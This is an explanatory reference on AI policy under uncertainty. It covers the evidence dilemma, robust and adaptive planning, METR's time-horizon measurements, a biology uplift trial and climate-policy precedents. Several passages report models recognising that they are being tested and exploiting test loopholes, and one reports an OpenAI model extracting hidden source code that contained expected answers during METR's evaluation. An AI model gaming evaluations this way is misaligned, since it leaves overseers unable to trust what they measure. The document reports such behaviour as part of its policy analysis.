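# Acting early or adjusting later: AI policy when there is little time to learn from evidence

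## The choice between acting early and adjusting later

A single general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. These systems have improved faster than researchers can establish their risks. A government concerned about those risks can either commit now to measures that should work however the technology develops, or take a small first step, watch what happens, and revise. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face the same choice when they decide which safeguards to adopt before anyone has shown they are needed.

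Adjusting later is attractive when so much is unknown, and governments handle many things that way. But it works only if the evidence arrives and a response is in place before the harm occurs or the situation becomes irreversible. Much of the argument about AI policy is about whether that condition holds.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face a problem usually called the evidence dilemma. Acting early on thin evidence may produce measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for a stronger case may leave a government unprepared for serious harm or unable to mitigate it. The term comes from a series of scientific reviews, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, tied the dilemma to the pace of progress. Capabilities sometimes jump, and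 risks can jump with them. Academic cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. Bengio argued that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable it is to prepare.

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the dilemma but changed the wording in a way that is easy to miss. In the 2025 version the price of acting early is mostly wasted effort. In the 2026 version early measures may do actual harm, and policymakers may entrench ones that do not work. (Neither edition recommends a policy.)

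The second edition also describes the causes of the dilemma. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Companies also know things about their systems that they do not publish. Competition and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, and Bengio and colleagues point out that these two problems persist even when the evidence is available. More evidence would therefore not resolve the dilemma unless somebody were able to act on it.

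### An older version of the problem

Scholars of technology knew of this problem long before general-purpose AI. It is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known line, which the writer Evgeny Morozov quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". At that stage the technology is still poorly understood, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

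One reason control gets harder, according to the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions organise themselves around a technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws several more reasons from Collingridge's books. Competition narrows the range of options people consider, and experts defend the technology they are committed to. Scale is another reason. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that long construction times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure made mistakes very expensive to correct.

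Collingridge advised society to prefer decisions whose errors people can discover quickly and fix cheaply, to keep alternatives alive, and to favour options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He even said that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. This advice is only partly usable for AI, because he was mostly thinking about which technologies to build. A government that regulates AI can make its own rules easy to correct, but companies choose the technology, so the government has much less say over whether the data centres and products are easy to correct.

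Genus and Stirling report a fair criticism from later writers that a split between "early" and "late" is too crude. Most of a technology's life lies in between, when people have partial knowledge and partial control, and any policy of adjustment has to work during that period.

### Robust plans and adaptive plans

A robust measure does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none of them. Such measures are meant for deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. AI policy seems to qualify, because expert views differ so much that averaging them would give an estimate neither side believes. Among the experts whose views Bengio summarised, some think that risks such as large-scale AI-enabled attacks or loss of control are decades away, while others expect that AI could cause harm on the scale of whole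 societies within a few years.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes worked out a method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. Their yardstick is regret: how much worse a strategy does, in a given future, than the best strategy for that same future would have done. If P(j, f) is the performance of strategy j in future f, then

Regret(j, f) = max P(j′, f) − P(j, f),

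where the maximum runs over every available strategy j′. A robust strategy has small regret over a wide range of futures and for people with different values. Analysts use a computer to generate a very large set of futures and then hunt through it for the ones in which the favoured strategy does badly. Ideally there are none. In practice there nearly always are, and the decision-maker should at least know which futures the choice treats as unimportant. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, describe the goal of the method in similarly modest terms, as satisfactory results in as many scenarios as possible.

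Sequential adaptation means taking a first step, learning from the results, and revising the policy at later decision points. Capacity-building means spending now on staff, information, testing and legal authority so that a later response is faster and better. Because capacity-building may restrict nobody today, it can look like waiting, and the difference becomes visible when something goes wrong.

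Lempert and his co-authors at RAND say that adaptive strategies are the most common way to achieve robustness, so a robust policy need not consist of firm early rules. Their example is a company that launches a product in a test market, expands if it sells, and withdraws or changes it if it does not. The company does not need to forecast demand correctly, and its regret is small in either case. A plan to adjust can therefore be the most robust plan available, if there is time to adjust. The test market works because a failed trial costs little and the sales figures come in before the company has invested much in the product.

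An adaptive plan also needs specifics, and one way to provide them is to name a trigger in advance, meaning an observable result or event that sets off a planned response. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated trigger is met. For instance, a developer might promise to tighten security and restrict access if testers find that a model can meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

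*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared prominent AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all of them contain ways to change the rules but none specifies what information would trigger a change. The paper suggests this may be an advantage on balance, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. That is a reasonable argument against too much detail, but the RAND study warns that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping that time will solve the problem or hand it to somebody else. If no trigger is named, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a government sincerely plans to adjust or is stalling.

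### The response window

How much time a plan to adjust has depends on three quantities that people often run together. The following sum keeps them apart. It is this reference's own bookkeeping, not a result from the literature:

W = T − E − L

T is the time until serious harm or lock-in, where lock-in means a state that is very difficult or impossible to reverse. E is the time until there is enough evidence to justify a response. L is the lead time between deciding on a measure and having it work. W, the response window, is the time left after subtracting E and L from T. When W is negative, waiting for enough evidence before responding fails.

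Suppose the harm is 36 months away, sufficient evidence takes 18 months, and a law takes 24 months to draft, pass and put into force. Then W = 36 − 18 − 24 = −6, and the law takes effect six months too late. If the government already has the staff and legal powers, so that L is only 9 months, W rises to +9 and waiting for the evidence is sensible. But if AI progress speeds up and T falls to 18 months, W = 18 − 18 − 9 = −9, even with L at 9. Responding faster can't make waiting work in this case, because the evidence arrives in the same month as the harm.

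These figures are illustrative, but this kind of mismatch exists. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

There are four levers that can turn a negative window around:

- Gather evidence sooner, which lowers E. Process regulation can help here: rules that require disclosure, testing, reporting or audit, without dictating what a system may do.
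- Respond faster, which lowers L. Trained staff, draft rules and standing legal powers all count, and so do private arrangements such as if-then commitments.
- Delay the harm, which raises T. A developer can release a model in stages. A government can use substantive regulation, meaning rules that forbid, limit or condition the development or use of a system.
- Act before the evidence, which takes E out of the sum and leaves T − L.

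The last lever is what people usually mean by acting early, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy will be ready in time. In the fast case, with T at 18 months and L at 9, a government that acts at once has nine months to spare. With the original lead time of 24 months, it would be six months late even if it decided today. So administrative speed should matter as much to people who want firm commitments now as to people who want to wait.

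The sum is also a simplification. E depends on how much evidence somebody decides is "enough". Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators might amend safety standards on interim results from red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour), before final results or comprehensive studies of the risk are available. That shortens E but leads to more false alarms. E and L can also overlap. A legislature that drafts a bill while the studies are still running can act months sooner than the sum implies.

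### What waiting costs

Nobody knows T, E or L precisely, so in practice the choice depends on q, the chance that a late response would still be in time.

Take a danger that is real with probability 0.2 and costs 100 (in any units) if nobody meets it. A measure that removes the danger costs 10, now or later. Committing now costs 10 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the government pays 10 when its response comes in time and suffers 100 when it does not. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

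0.2 × [10q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 18q.

Under a third policy, the government builds capacity first and then waits as before. Building capacity costs 1 and raises q by 0.4, up to a maximum of 1.

| Chance that a late response is in time (q) | Commit now | Wait | Build capacity, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 19.1 | 12.9 |

Waiting without building capacity is better than committing only when q is above about 0.56. Building capacity while waiting lowers that threshold to about 0.21. Below the lower threshold, committing is still better. This is the case in the bottom row, where building capacity improves waiting a lot, but not enough to make up for how poor an option waiting was to begin with.

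The middle row is also useful because the parties to an AI debate will not agree that the probability of danger is 0.2. With q at 0.3, capacity-building is the cheapest of the three policies at any probability between roughly 3% and 24%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight could support the same budget. Across that range, this adaptive policy is robust in the sense defined above.

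Ranking the options by regret gives a different result. The largest possible regret from committing early is 10, the money wasted if the danger was never real. A government that builds capacity and still responds too late loses 101 in total, when with foresight it would have lost only 10, so its regret is 91. The statistician Leonard Savage described a rule of minimising the largest possible regret, which favours commitment whenever a late response could still fail. The RAND study cautions that this rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and can produce clearly unreasonable choices. Still, anyone who would rather waste 10 many times than lose 100 once has grounds to commit early even in the middle row.

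The example leaves out false alarms, so the waiting government never pays for a response it did not need. It also assumes that the measure always works, which is generous. Some current rules set duties by the amount of computing power used in training, and Bengio and colleagues note that such thresholds may lose their effectiveness as developers get better results by using more computing power when a model answers. Finally, the example assumes that the measure does no harm beyond its price, and dropping this assumption can reverse the result. If the measure cost more than 20 including its side effects, committing now would be worse than waiting in every row, since waiting never costs more than 20.

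The example also treats the costs as fixed, and Kolt and colleagues argue that real costs are not. Where a failure can spread through connected systems, as when an AI system is part of critical infrastructure, the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action, such as extra guardrails, often only add up. On that view, the 100 grows with every month of delay and the 10 does not, which favours acting early. They limit the argument to risks that spread swiftly and systemically, and leave its application to particular settings for later work. The claim about early action is the weak part of the argument. Extra guardrails on one product probably do have an additive cost, but a rule that holds back a whole line of research may not, because later discoveries build on earlier ones and the loss can compound too.

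### Lock-in runs both ways

The clearest irreversible step in AI is the release of an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall the copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates. If evidence later shows that the model is dangerous, it is too late to withhold it. A system can also become hard to withdraw without any single decision, through the kind of gradual dependence Collingridge described, once hospitals, banks and ministries have built their work around it.

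Rules can lock in as well. Collingridge's reasoning about technology also applies to regulation, since even a bad rule becomes hard to remove once people's jobs and investments depend on it. The standard objection to precaution, which Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, is that it gives up the gains from new technology. Some of those losses can be permanent. If a rule that delays a treatment turns out to be a mistake, reversing it does not help the patients who died waiting.

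Both sides can appeal to irreversibility, so the appeal does not settle the matter. Each policy has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Holding off lets a government still choose to leave the technology alone, while restricting early lets it still choose never to suffer the harm. Economists have a formal theory of how to weigh such options, but the practical test is which option would be lost first and whether the evidence would arrive before then.

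Some rules are much easier to undo than others, partly because of how they are designed. A requirement to report test results is fairly easy to repeal, and officials keep what they learned while it was in force. The form of law also matters. According to the comparison by Kolt and colleagues, the EU's AI Act is difficult to amend as a whole, though it contains procedures for updating certain key provisions. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 is at the other extreme. It introduced binding reporting requirements, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order that a new president can cancel so easily is unlikely to entrench a mistake, but it is also poor protection against a danger that arrives after a change of president.

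## How long evidence about AI risk takes to arrive

Whether waiting works depends heavily on E, the time it takes to gather enough evidence. The dates are known in a few cases, of which the clearest is biological weapons. The best language models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so governments and companies worry that a model could coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Until recently, few studies had tested this in a real laboratory, and those had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

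### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial so far. They randomly assigned 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters.

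Participants worked alone from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers set the goal of each task and provided a stocked laboratory, but no scientific instructions. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

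The main measure was whether somebody completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The most suggestive difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it just missed statistical significance. Because so few people completed all the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI slightly reducing people's chance of success to more than doubling it.

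The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect, at least for those models and users, but poor evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

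The other limits do not all bias the result the same way. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial. But they had only four hours of training with the models, and many never learned to get much help from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone with more practice or a better model might do considerably better.

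Better models were already out when the results appeared. The trial included GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last week. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the final session. By then METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, had measured newer releases from all three companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex two days after the paper came out, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

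Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as an estimate of the worst that current models could do, and they conclude that biosecurity policy must be adaptive and rest on continuous testing. That advice is sensible, but repeating the trial with newer models would take just as long because the cells would grow no faster. Companies had to decide on safeguards without such results, and several had already added them because they could not rule out the danger.

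### A measure that ran out of tasks

It is hard to say how much a six-month delay matters without some measure of how fast models improve. The best-known one is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

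P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and its professionals start each one without the background knowledge an employee would have. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for eight hours or can do a professional's job for a day, though people often read it that way.

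When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling time (METR, 2026). It was 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table below shows how many times longer the horizon would become at these rates, with 131 days rounded to four months.

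| Time that passes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (from the biology trial's last session to its publication) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 18 months (time to gather evidence in the earlier worked example) | 6 times | 23 times | 70 times |
| 24 months (time to pass a law in the same example) | 11 times | 64 times | 300 times |

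The last column is the least reliable, since it extrapolates from the shortest stretch of data and METR gave no confidence interval for it. A horizon 23 times longer also doesn't mean 23 times the danger. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a study begun today will probably describe models far behind those in use when a law based on it takes effect.

Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a forecast, made when the best model's horizon was roughly five hours, that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after that model, reached about 12 hours.

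By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that a model fails, and it acknowledged in January that the newest models could already do nearly everything in the suite. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are slow to make because someone has to find out how long a person takes to do them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that last eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Each doubling of the horizon also doubles the paid human time needed to check a task properly, so measurement gets more expensive while there is less time to do it.

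In June the measurement nearly broke down altogether. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In some runs the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat those runs in three ways, and the results were incompatible:

- Counting them as failures, its normal practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
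- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, so the scoring rule for cheating changed the result as much as eighteen months of progress would at the four-month rate. METR endorsed none of the three values. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. This is uncomfortable for a regulator, because an independent measurement became a judgement that relied partly on the developer's own figures.

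METR published its next measurements on 20 November, more than six months after the notice about the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement: when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

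### The evaluation gap and what companies know

Reviews of the evidence take even longer, because their writers must wait for the studies. The International AI Safety Report began as a yearly publication in January 2025. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first of its interim Key Updates in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the first edition appeared, models trained to reason through a problem before answering were new and their implications uncertain. By the time of the update, all the major developers trained models this way, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

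Publishing more often removes one delay, but findings still have to wait for studies to be finished. The first update had plenty of test scores but much less on real-world effects, where the evidence on productivity was mixed and good data were still scarce. Test scores are a weak guide to what happens in use, a problem researchers call the evaluation gap. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that this gap had become harder to manage. Models more often recognise that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

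In the biology trial, by contrast, high benchmark scores suggested more help than beginners actually got. The direction of the error seems to change from one risk to the next, so a regulator can't apply the same correction to every test. Each risk needs its own slow study in realistic conditions.

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside companies. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared only a week after the work ended, but METR reported in it that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder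 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because publishing evidence of a risk can sometimes increase the risk. In those cases, a government can see the evidence only through confidential access.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long outsiders wait for this evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this possibility on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Anthropic had published its own risk report in August, but according to KSL's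 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

Eleven weeks inside a company is also unusual. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to check it before release. A full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, even with no new tasks to build.

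### Reasons to think time is short

Slow evidence alone does not support the premise that the window is narrow. If a trial takes a year and a law takes two more, there is still time to wait for the trial's results when the harm is more than three years away. The premise also requires T, the time until the harm, to be short, and much of the support for a short T comes from the use of AI in AI research.

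METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

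The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive, as he acknowledges, because it uses one year of results from one company, on an index of tasks that are easy to check, to forecast all of research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave METR speedup estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Part of Anthropic's speedup may therefore have come from catching up with other developers.

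Researchers doing less speculative work also take short timelines seriously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews the main ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect such systems within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues don't endorse a date, but they say that if such capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

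### Reasons to think there is more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and adopting those products across an economy. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but the later steps usually take decades because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned buildings and production around them. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm. On this view, society will have time to notice problems and adjust, and governments should focus on resilience.

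Large surveys also give later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition of it. The most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite also has a median of 2047, for machines that outperform people at every task. But that median was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted only a year before. A policymaker could reasonably prefer 2047 to 2028 as a best guess and still not want to base policy on an estimate that changes so much between surveys.

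The most direct challenge to forecasts based on benchmarks comes from work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. He found about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The forecasters had expected hours. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than they had projected.

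OpenAI's account of its own research looks different. *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. By October, the agents were completing a larger share of the longer tasks than they had of tasks half as long in March. The task length they could manage at that modest success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Both accounts can be right, because agents now complete long tasks fairly often but only short ones reliably.

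As recently as September, evidence on research speed also did not show a sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.5 times or more. METR's November figure was higher, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The doubling is still not established, since the lower end of METR's interval is also 1.5. The cause is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending can also go on staff and experiments, so the two analyses need not conflict.

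### The two sides often mean different harms

Part of this dispute disappears once T refers to a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or hospitals that cannot function without a flawed system. It is much weaker for harms that a few users can cause. Someone who wants to break into a bank's network does not have to wait for other businesses to reorganise around AI. In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies.

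The reliability needed also depends on the use. A business that lets an agent run its payroll needs it to be right nearly every time, so Naam's 80% figures, or stricter ones, are the relevant measure. An attacker who loses little by failing may be content with 50%, even though most employers would find that too unreliable. If attempts were independent, at least one of four tries at 50% would succeed about 94% of the time, but METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying helps only with the rest.

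A government could therefore have decades to adapt its labour law but very little time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could not infer this difference from a median date for AGI or a single doubling time.

### What would separate the two views

Sarma and colleagues propose two observable triggers for revising a long timeline: an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own, and substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Both are good tests in principle, but they would be met late. If AI were already doing most of AI research, the acceleration people want to be warned about would probably be well under way. The evidence in this section suggests some earlier signs.

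| What to watch | Recent reading | What would point to a narrow window |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (Naam) | The length doubles every few months, as benchmark horizons have |
| Growth of benchmark scores across all developers | 1.4 times the earlier rate (Bot Mutiny, on METR's estimate) | The figure climbs towards Anthropic's 1.9 and stays there |
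| Work that calls for judgement | METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful (Newsroom America) | Experts start to use what models produce |
| Help for beginners in a laboratory | About 1.4 times per task with mid-2025 models (Hong and colleagues) | A larger trial with current models finds a clear effect |

If the first three readings barely change over the next year, the case for a long T becomes much stronger, at least for harms that depend on AI doing research by itself. The fourth reading can change independently of the others, because a model that is poor at research may still be good at teaching people laboratory work.

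Some readings are easier to get than others. OpenAI has published its task data twice and argues that the law should require all developers to report such indicators. Anthropic has let outsiders see more but publish less. Sarma and colleagues observe that companies are best placed to track the automation of their own research, but that none has much reason to disclose it while competitors stay silent. A reporting rule could shorten E by months with fairly little burden, and would be worth having on either view of the timeline. It would shorten E much less for evidence like the laboratory trial, where most of the delay came from running the experiment and analysing the results.

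## Two earlier cases: climate policy and the 2020 pandemic

Researchers can still only forecast the consequences of responding late to AI, but they have worked out the consequences of delay in some detail for climate change and Covid-19. Governments had decades to learn about climate change before most of the harm, but only days with Covid-19.

### A modest first step on climate

In the early 1990s governments were arguing over whether to cut greenhouse-gas emissions at once or wait for better science. In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) pointed out that any policy adopted then would need revision as the science improved. They therefore modelled two decisions in sequence.

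In the first stage, from 1992 to 2002, the world makes either moderate or aggressive cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It then learns how sensitive the climate is to these gases, and in the second stage it takes the cheapest path that keeps warming below a chosen limit. The comparison uses the total cost of both stages, because spending less in the first can make the second more expensive.

The moderate and aggressive starts had fairly similar overall costs. The moderate start was cheaper unless the climate proved very sensitive or the limit on warming was strict. As an invented example, suppose the world emits 90 units in the first decade after a moderate start and 70 after an aggressive one. If the limit allows 1,000 units in total, the moderate start leaves 910 for later instead of 930, about 2% less. If the limit allows only 150, the moderate start leaves 60 instead of 80, a quarter less,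 so the later cuts have to be much steeper.

This result mostly held when Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt tested abrupt changes in the climate in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*. They tried sudden changes in ocean circulation, methane sources, the natural sinks that absorb carbon dioxide, and the climate's sensitivity. These raised long-term costs but hardly changed the difference between the two starts. Only a jump in sensitivity had much effect on which start was better for a given limit. Cheaper ways of cutting emissions saved far more than picking the right start.

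This fits Lempert and Hammitt's advice in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (1993). They thought that research on low-emission technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than targets and timetables. In effect, they recommended using the next ten years to build capacity.

The two-stage model favors a modest start in one respect, because it assumes that the second decision always happens and is always the right one. Real governments could put that decision off. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1992 level. The comparison leaves out the real possibility that a modest start would have a weak follow-up.

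### Testing a strategy against many futures

*When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes, 1996) compared climate policies without assuming that anyone knew the odds of different futures. Most studies at the time looked for the plan with the best expected balance of costs and benefits. Lempert and his co-authors instead built a large set of possible futures, including some with abrupt climate change and some in which a breakthrough makes emission cuts very cheap. They then ran three policies through linked models of the climate and the economy. One did little, another held emissions steady, and the third could change course in response to what happened.

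Each fixed policy did well when the forecast behind it was right and failed badly when that forecast was wrong. The adaptive policy avoided the large failures. This is unsurprising, since a policy that can respond to observations should do better than one that can't, provided the observations are good.

The procedure has had more influence than the result. It grew into the method of the 2003 RAND study, now called Robust Decision Making, which has four steps:

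1. List the strategies worth considering, including some that change course.
2. Run each one through a large set of futures.
3. Find the futures in which each strategy has high regret, and work out what those futures have in common.
4. Add triggers so that the strategy changes course before it fails, and run everything again.

The invented example below shows the steps at work. Each cell gives the total cost of a strategy, followed by its regret in brackets.

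| Strategy | Mild warming | Severe warming | Abrupt warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 2 (0) | 40 (25) | 60 (40) |
| Hold emissions steady | 15 (13) | 15 (0) | 20 (0) |
| Adapt to observed damage | 3 (1) | 20 (5) | 50 (30) |
| Adapt to an early warning sign | 5 (3) | 17 (2) | 25 (5) |

An analyst might start with the first three rows. Adapting to observed damage looks good unless warming is abrupt, because the damage then shows up too late for a response to help. So the analyst uses an earlier sign as the trigger instead, which gives the strategy in the last row. It does slightly worse when warming is mild, since some alarms are false, but its regret never exceeds 5.

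This only works if an early sign exists. The analyst also has to think of abrupt warming, because the computer tests strategies only against the futures that someone has included.

### Setting a trigger early enough

Even a well-chosen trigger can go off too late. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a planning method that addresses this problem, developed largely for water management. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure will stop being good enough. They then draw something like a metro map, showing which measures could take over at that point and which ones an earlier choice would rule out. Finally, they choose signs to monitor and set triggers early enough for the next measure to be ready.

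For something that rises steadily, the arithmetic is simple:

trigger level = failure level − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a sea barrier works until the sea has risen 60 cm, a replacement takes 30 years to build, and the sea rises by 0.5 cm a year. Work on the replacement must start by the time the sea has risen 45 cm (60 − 0.5 × 30). If the sea instead rises by 1 cm a year, work must start by 30 cm. A government that learns of the faster rate when the sea has risen 40 cm has 20 years left to build a replacement that takes 30 years.

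A lead time of that length is realistic. According to ClimateChangePost, the Dutch programme of dikes and storm barriers that followed a disastrous flood took about half a century.

A trigger therefore needs a margin for acceleration, and choosing the size of that margin requires a forecast. Adaptive planning needs less forecasting than a fixed plan, but it still needs some.

### When learning is slow or misleading

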